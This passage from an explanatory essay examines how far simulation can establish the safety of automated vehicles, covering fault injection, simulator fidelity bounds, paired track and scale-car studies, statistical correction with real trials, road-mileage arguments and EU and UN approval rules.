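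The tests of openpilot show how much a result can depend on the sensors. Fog took effect in 339 runs, counting both kinds of timing, and only one had a hazard. These runs show that a substitute program could find lane markings through a mild imitation of fog, but they don't show how well openpilot itself copes with real fog. Openpilot's vision software was not public, so the researchers wrote a replacement that looked for lane markings in recorded photographs. They imitated fog by adding blurred noise and reducing the contrast of the background to between 40% and 90%, however far away each object was. In the real fog described earlier, a lorry at 100 m keeps only 0.25% of its contrast. The simulated car also followed the vehicle ahead mainly by radar, which the altered images did not affect.

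Injected faults also have to resemble real ones. DriveFI doubles or halves a measured speed, since the driving software might detect a larger error. A real speed sensor might drift by 1% a minute, and a system that survives the sudden change may not detect the drift.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) change what the perception software reports to the controller, for example by deleting a vehicle, inventing one or delaying the information, without modelling the cause of the fault. This is a promising way to prepare for unforeseen conditions, because a missing vehicle has the same effect on the controller whether the cause is fog, dust or something nobody has thought of. The method covers only the effects that testers have chosen to inject, and it can't show how likely a particular condition is to produce them.

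They simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, with a handwritten rule instead of a neural network choosing a gap in the traffic. In 18,356 runs, false perceptions multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall and by 5.2 when the software missed a vehicle. The overall figure depends on the mix of tests, and nobody knows which mix matches real traffic. Of the 20 settings, eight rotated the positions of other vehicles and only three deleted a vehicle. The probability of a false perception ranged from 1% to 50% to cover both rare and frequent events.

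Any overall failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a car fails on one in 10,000 simulated trips in clear weather and on one in ten in fog. If one trip in 1,000 is foggy, the car fails on about 2 in 10,000 trips overall. If one in 100 is foggy, it fails on about 11 in 10,000. A simulator that is perfectly accurate about both kinds of weather can therefore give an overall rate that is wrong by a factor of more than five if it assumes the wrong frequency of fog.

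### Why a pass cannot establish fidelity

Measuring a simulation's fidelity requires comparing it with the real system, but simulated runs sample only the simulation. A million runs can describe the simulation's behaviour very precisely without providing any information about how closely it matches the road.

Comparing the simulator with recorded tests does provide such information, but only about the conditions in those tests. Suppose a real car takes 0.2 s to build up brake pressure and then slows at 6 m/s². From 20 m/s it stops in

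20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 37.3 m.

A simulator with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7.32 m/s² gives the same stopping distance of 37.3 m. If the engineers recorded only stopping distances from 20 m/s, they could not tell this simulator from a correct one. But at 30 m/s the real car needs 81 m and the simulated one only 76.5 m, so the simulated car could stop short of an obstacle that the real one would hit. Recording stops at several speeds would expose this error, but the simulator could still differ from the real car on a wet road, on a slope or with worn tyres.

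Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made the general argument in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), which covers models of natural systems such as groundwater flow. These systems are open, meaning that outside influences act on them and nobody knows all the relevant inputs. Different models can therefore fit the same observations, and errors in one part of a model can cancel errors in another, as in the braking example. They conclude that agreement with observations can partially support a model but cannot prove it true.

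A car is easier to study than an aquifer because engineers can repeat a braking test as often as they like, but the road around the car is just as open a system. Zhang and Li criticised studies that could not prove the fidelity of their simulation models. If Oreskes and her co-authors are right, no simulation study could have proved its model's fidelity, so the criticism applies to simulation testing as a whole.

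The usual reply is that a model doesn't have to be true in every respect. The philosopher Wendy Parker, for instance, has argued that people should judge models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. A simulator doesn't need realistic rain to test whether the software crashes when someone unplugs the camera. If a simulated car stops from 20 m/s with 2 m to spare, the conclusion that the real car can stop in time still holds if its brakes are up to 6% weaker than the simulated ones, and engineers can check that on a test track.

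This is a good answer for narrow purposes like these, because the purpose determines what to measure. It is less convincing when the purpose is to show that a car is safe on public roads, because the measurements would have to cover every condition the car will meet, including those nobody has foreseen.

An unexpected environmental condition is usually missing from both the list of test scenarios and the simulator's physics. Varying the tests at random does not help, because a simulator that doesn't model dust will never produce a dust cloud, however many combinations of speed, traffic and sunlight it tries. Random testing can still reveal unexpected combinations of things the simulator does model. For example, tests by Jha and colleagues showed that Apollo tends to follow the vehicle ahead when it loses the lane markings, so losing them became critical in bends with no vehicle to follow.

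### How far the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one

A simple inequality shows how much depends on fidelity:

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d.

Here d is the total variation distance between real and simulated runs, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in real runs and its probability in simulated runs. For example, if 1% of real runs and 0.2% of simulated runs involve heavy rain, d is at least 0.8%. The inequality holds because a failure is also an event, so its probabilities in real and simulated runs can't differ by more than d.

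Simulation can make the first term on the right very small. If the failure probability per run is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million runs without a failure, engineers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is at most 3 in a million.

Now suppose one real trip in 1,000 meets a condition that the simulator doesn't contain, and the car fails on half of those trips. The real failure rate is then at least

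0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005,

or 5 in 10,000. That is about 167 times the limit of 3 in a million, although every simulated run passed and the statistics are correct. The inequality is also correct, since d is at least 0.001 in this case. The engineers don't know that, because they don't know about the condition.

More simulation would hardly help them. If d is exactly 0.001, the limits are:

| Runs without a failure | Simulated failure rate, at most | Real failure rate, at most |
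|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.003 in 1,000 | 1.003 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00003 in 1,000 | 1.00003 in 1,000 |

Beyond about 10,000 runs, almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from d, and determining d requires measurements of the real system. If the real failure rate is 5 in 10,000, about 6,000 representative real trips would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. In this example, real trips could reveal a problem that a million simulated ones cannot, but they would also put people at risk.

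The inequality gives a limit too pessimistic to be useful when d is close to 1. This happens if the comparison covers every detail of a run, because no simulated picture matches a real one in every pixel. Engineers can instead compare only the quantities that define a failure, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. This usually gives a much smaller d, and the inequality still holds.

The limit of 3/n also holds only if the runs are independent random samples of the simulated traffic. A million slight variations of one overtaking manoeuvre don't qualify. Tests chosen because they are dangerous don't qualify either, unless the engineers know how often each would occur and weight the results accordingly.

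### What simulation can establish

Simulation is better at revealing mistakes than at ruling them out. In the openpilot tests, wrong distances from the camera alone caused no hazards in 557 runs, while wrong distances from both the camera and the radar caused hazards in 152 of 557. The camera errors alone were harmless because openpilot relied mainly on the radar, which doesn't mean the camera's distance is safe to ignore. Rubaiyat and colleagues found that the camera could not prevent collisions when the radar was wrong. This weakness comes from how the software combines its inputs, so it would probably exist on a real road too, even though the simulated camera images were unrealistic.

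Engineers can also use a simulator to compare designs, because some of its errors affect both designs equally and partly cancel. The comparison should change only one thing at a time. Jha and colleagues found NVIDIA's system less vulnerable than Apollo to losing the lane markings, and they attribute this partly to an extra network that detects free road. But NVIDIA's system drove on motorways in one simulator and Apollo drove through cities in another, so the difference may have other causes. Even a fair comparison can favour the wrong design if the simulator omits the conditions in which the two perform differently. Without fog, for example, a car that relies on cameras alone may do as well as one that also has radar.

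A single failure is enough to refute a claim that a car is always safe. For example, a simulated stop from 20 m/s on a wet road that takes 66.7 m disproves the claim that the car can always stop within the 50 m it can see, provided the braking model is right. Engineers can trust a pass only if they trust everything in the simulator that could have hidden a failure. For a failure, they need to trust only the parts that produced it, which they can often check by repeating the situation on a test track.

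Not every simulated failure passes that check. Artificial rain caused hazards in 130 of the 140 guided runs in which it took effect, but those hazards may come from a weakness in the substitute lane detector or in the artificial raindrops. Finding out would require testing openpilot's own vision network on pictures taken in real rain.

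## Checking the simulator against the real system

Engineers can take tests that the software passed in simulation, as well as ones it failed, and repeat them on the real machine to find out how often the simulator hides a problem. Real tests need staff, equipment and time, so engineers have to learn as much as possible from a small number of them.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. About three quarters try to reduce the differences, mainly by making the traffic or the sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, for example of both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. More realistic images don't necessarily make a test's result more reliable, and finding out whether they do requires running the same test in simulation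 and in the real world.

### A full-size car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked a simulator against a real car running Baidu's Apollo software. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and then walks on. The researchers built a simulated copy of a test site in California and varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests.

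They chose seven of these tests for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road in front of a real car:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the six unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The researchers blamed four of the six on the planning software, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and driving past.

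Fremont and colleagues conclude that simulation is effective at choosing tests for the track, and their results support this, but there is less evidence that a simulated pass is reliable. If one in 15 simulated passes is really unsafe, as on the track, the 1,268 passes would include about 85 real failures, compared with about 16 among the 26 or so simulated failures. The simulator would then have passed five out of six of the tests that would really fail. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose ten of the 15 runs from tests close to failure. But this is uncertain, because five clearly safe runs without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of 45%.

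Repeated runs of the same test on the track also gave very different results. In five runs of one test, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m, compared with 4.8 m in the simulation. Some of this variation came from the track equipment, because an operator had to release the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To allow for such errors, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs using the actual timing and movements from each. They compared the car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. The distance averaged between 5 and 11 (in metres or seconds) for each run, compared with between 1 and 4 among repeated simulations of the same run. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

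Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. At 25 runs a day, repeating all 1,294 simulated tests would take 52 days. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of simulated passes fail in reality, testers would have to repeat about 300 randomly chosen passes on the track without a failure, which would take 12 days. Those runs would cover one intersection, one manoeuvre and one pedestrian.

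### Small cars and mixed reality

Tests with model cars are cheaper, and a crash does little damage. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m track and a simulated copy of both. Three types of neural network had to keep the car on the track while a program altered the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at five strengths. This gave 285 pairs of real and simulated tests. The outcomes were equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

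The researchers examined whether engineers could have predicted the real result in 86 of the tests that the car passed in simulation. The real car left the track at least briefly in 25 of them, or 29%. Under deliberate attacks on the images, however, the car never did worse in reality across 36 pairs of simulated and real tests, and it did worse in simulation in 16. This may be because noise in real images disrupts a carefully calculated attack.

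The researchers trained a separate copy of each network for each world, using images from that world, so some of the differences in these figures may come from the networks rather than the simulator. They also used software to add the fog to the images in both worlds, so the tests don't show how the networks would drive through real fog.

Stocco and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of real tests. They ran each network repeatedly on the same image with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and used the spread of the steering commands to measure uncertainty. Engineers could then repeat on the real system only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty. This would have avoided 44 of the 86 real tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures, missing 16% of them. The researchers report a loss of 5% because they count the missed failures as a share of all 86 tests, but the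 16% figure matters more for safety.

A newer study examines which parts of the simulation cause the errors. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, again used a small car, but tested the same controllers in every setting. One was a camera network trained on real images, and the other was a modular system that detected obstacles by lidar. Besides ordinary simulation, they drove the real car with simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, which inserts virtual objects into the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed:

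| Test | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacles in and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation sometimes produced too many failures and sometimes too few, while mixed reality matched the real failure counts. The samples are small, however. If reality and simulation had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as 0 of 5 against 5 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time, but one as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time. In an easier test with obstacles on straight sections, neither controller failed in any setting.

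Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles. It passed all eight runs in both reality and simulation, so its real-world failures came from obstacle detection. The simulated car's physics was also inaccurate. With the same steering commands, its left turns had an average radius of about 1 m, compared with 1.8 m for the real car. This error hardly affected the test with true obstacle positions, probably because the controller kept correcting the car's path. Improving only the steering model would therefore have corrected a large error without revealing the failures.

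The study used more than 20 hours of real driving and a motion-capture system that located the car to within a millimetre, so that the virtual objects appeared in the right places. Such precise tracking is harder to arrange on a public road. Lambertenghi and colleagues also caution in their 2026 survey that tests with a small physical car do not by themselves show that the results transfer to full-size vehicles.

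Paired tests start from a scenario somebody has written, so they don't search for unforeseen conditions. They can still reveal one by accident, because a real test site contains details missing from the simulator. For example, Fremont and colleagues noticed that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. The tests can only reveal conditions present at the site, so testing on a dry track in California won't reveal a problem with snow.

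### Bounding the gap between measurements

Paired tests compare individual runs, while a simulation-gap function gives an upper limit on how far the real machine's next state can differ from the model's prediction, for every state and command within a chosen range. Engineers measure the gap at sample points and extend the limit to the points in between by assuming that the gap cannot change faster than a certain rate, called the Lipschitz constant.

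Suppose the largest gap at the sample points is 0.05, the Lipschitz constant is 0.8, and no point in the range is more than 0.1 away from a sample. The gap is then at most

0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.13

everywhere in the range. A designer can treat this as a disturbance of up to 0.13 in either direction and look for a controller that stays safe despite it. This is similar to allowing for a range of braking strengths in the Simplex example, except that the range comes from measurements.

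A single limit may be too cautious where the gap is small, because it must also cover conditions such as high speed, where the gap is often larger. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) therefore train a neural network to give a separate limit for each state and command. They must add a further allowance for how quickly the network's output can change between samples. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) extend the idea to machines that respond slightly differently each time. They use an adjustable formula instead of a network and average the response over 1,000 repetitions at each sample point.

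The number of samples needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. If a variable runs from 0 to 1, five evenly spaced samples are enough to put every value within 0.1 of a sample. At the same spacing, six variables require 5⁶ = 15,625 samples, and twelve require about 244 million. An aircraft model has twelve variables if it includes three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. If each measurement on a real machine took 10 s, 15,625 samples would take 43 hours and 244 million would take 77 years. With 1,000 repetitions per sample, even the six-variable case would take about five years.

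The limit also becomes looser, because small distances in several variables add up. With six variables, the nearest sample can be 0.1 × √6 = 0.24 away, which raises the limit from 0.13 to 0.25. With twelve variables, the limit rises to 0.33.

Both papers compare simple equations of motion with a more detailed physics simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet, and use the simulator in place of a real machine. They therefore measure the gap between two models, and both leave real-world measurements to future work.

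Sangeerth and colleagues' results still show how a formal limit can fail. An earlier version of the method assumed that the detailed simulator always responds in the same way. When they tested a controller based on that version in a simulator with random variation, a wheeled robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. Their new controller caused no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. However, its guarantee, which holds with a probability of about 96%, covers only the robot's average path, which can clear an obstacle even if some individual paths hit it. The limit is also very loose, because it allows a position error of about 0.11 m per time step, although the robot can move only 0.01 m in that time.

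The Lipschitz constant is another weak point, because both papers estimate it from data. If tyres grip well up to a certain braking force and then slide, the gap may jump between two samples, and the estimate may be too low. A more basic problem is that the method covers unforeseen combinations of the variables it includes, but not a variable that nobody thought of. If engineers take all their samples on a dry road, the limit applies to a dry road, and more dry-road samples won't extend it to ice.

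### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Often the aim is only to estimate how frequently a machine succeeds, which takes far fewer measurements than limiting the gap everywhere. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct the average of many simulated ones. Their method is called SureSim, and its estimate is

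average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score).

The first average covers all simulated trials, and the second covers only those that the robot also performed in reality. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 760 simulated trials. Engineers repeat 60 of them, chosen at random, with the real robot. It succeeds in 65% of these, compared with 78% in simulation. The correction is 65 − 78 = −13 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 80 − 13 = 67%.

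The simulator can be wrong by a large amount, provided it is wrong in a consistent way. If it always overestimates success by the same amount, a few pairs are enough to measure the error. If its errors vary widely from trial to trial, the correction is itself uncertain. With plenty of simulated trials, the method improves on using the real trials alone only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores have the same variance, the variance of their difference is

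2 × (1 − correlation) × variance of the real scores,

so the correlation has to be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One controller was a diffusion model trained to pick up a tomato, and the other was the larger robot model π0. Each test used 60 pairs:

| Test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion controller, various objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
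| π0, objects in four possible positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, objects in three of those positions | −0.05 | none |

In the first two tests, simulation made 60 real trials about as informative as 75 to 80 without it. The last test left out a position that was difficult both in reality and in simulation. The simulator could apparently distinguish that position from the easy ones, but it could not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A simulator that is useful for one set of tests can therefore be useless for a slightly different set. Adding simulated trials also stops helping beyond a certain point. In tests of π0 with up to 50,000 simulated trials, SureSim's precision stopped improving by about 5,000.

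The guarantee requires all trials, real and simulated, to be independent random samples of the conditions in which the robot will work, which is difficult to arrange. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, which they treated as representative of the objects they were interested in. For the additional simulated trials, they used objects from a digital library and removed those that did not resemble any of the real ones. If the success rate were 5 percentage points higher on the library objects because they were easier to grasp, the estimate in the example above would be almost 5 points too high. The correction would not remove this error, because it only compares real and simulated trials of the same objects.

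The method also works better for a success rate of 67% than for very rare failures. Even if reality and simulation agree in all 60 pairs, the real robot could still fail in up to 5% of the trials it passes in simulation. Sixty pairs are far too few for a car that is supposed to fail less than once in a million trips.

This approach can in principle detect unforeseen conditions, because random samples from real use can include any condition that occurs there. But a condition that occurs in one in 1,000 trials has only a 6% chance of appearing among 60 random trials. If engineers choose the trials themselves or run them all in a laboratory, the condition may have no chance of appearing.

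### Counting miles on the road

Regular operation provides far more real trials than a laboratory or a track. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would need to cover without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule that limits a failure rate to 3/n after n passes, the fleet needs

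3 / (1.09 / 100 million) = 275 million miles

for 95% confidence. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

In 2016 this was a strong argument that road testing could not establish safety before a launch. Lambertenghi and colleagues still cite the need for hundreds of millions of kilometres as a reason to use simulation, but fleets have grown since then. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver. If each of its 4,488 driverless vehicles drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 13 months. A large operator can now drive that many miles, although most of them come after the launch.

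It is harder to say which miles count. The calculation assumes that the same system drives them all, but companies change their software often. Suppose Waymo released a major update every six weeks. The fleet would drive about 28 million miles with each version, and even without a death, the upper limit would be

3 / 28 million = 10.7 deaths per 100 million miles,

or about ten times the human rate. Engineers could count some of the earlier miles if they showed that the update had not changed how the car drives in most situations. They would probably use simulation to show this, and would then need evidence that the simulator reproduces the relevant behaviour.

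New cities raise a similar problem, because miles on dry streets in Phoenix are weak evidence about safety in Texas floods or Minneapolis snow. An average can also hide a dangerous condition. If 0.1% of 275 million miles are in dense fog, the fleet has driven 275,000 miles in fog. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate in fog is still about 1,000 times the human average for all conditions.

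More frequent events, such as injuries, give an earlier indication. The US rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, which a fleet of Waymo's size could drive in less than a week. In practice some injuries will occur, so engineers would compare rates instead. Low injury rates are encouraging, but they don't rule out a rare condition in which most crashes are fatal.

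Driving on real roads does expose the software to conditions that nobody foresaw. But a company has to notice and record these events, and the gaps in Tesla's crash data show that this doesn't always happen.

### What approval rules require

European and UN rules let manufacturers use simulation as evidence only if they also provide evidence about the simulator. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer to show what its simulation tools cover, that they are valid for the scenario in question, and how their results correlate with physical tests.

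The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, is more detailed. It bases a simulator's credibility on five properties:

- capability, or what the simulator can represent and what risks come with using it
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, including the training and experience that its users need
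- fitness for purpose, or how suitable it is for assessing this vehicle in its permitted operating conditions

These rules require paired tests and supporting documents for a declared purpose, not proof that a simulator matches reality in every respect. Parker's argument supports this narrower standard. But manufacturers can compare the simulator with reality only in conditions they have thought of. For other conditions, the EU regulation relies on reports from vehicles in service, which manufacturers must submit after approval.
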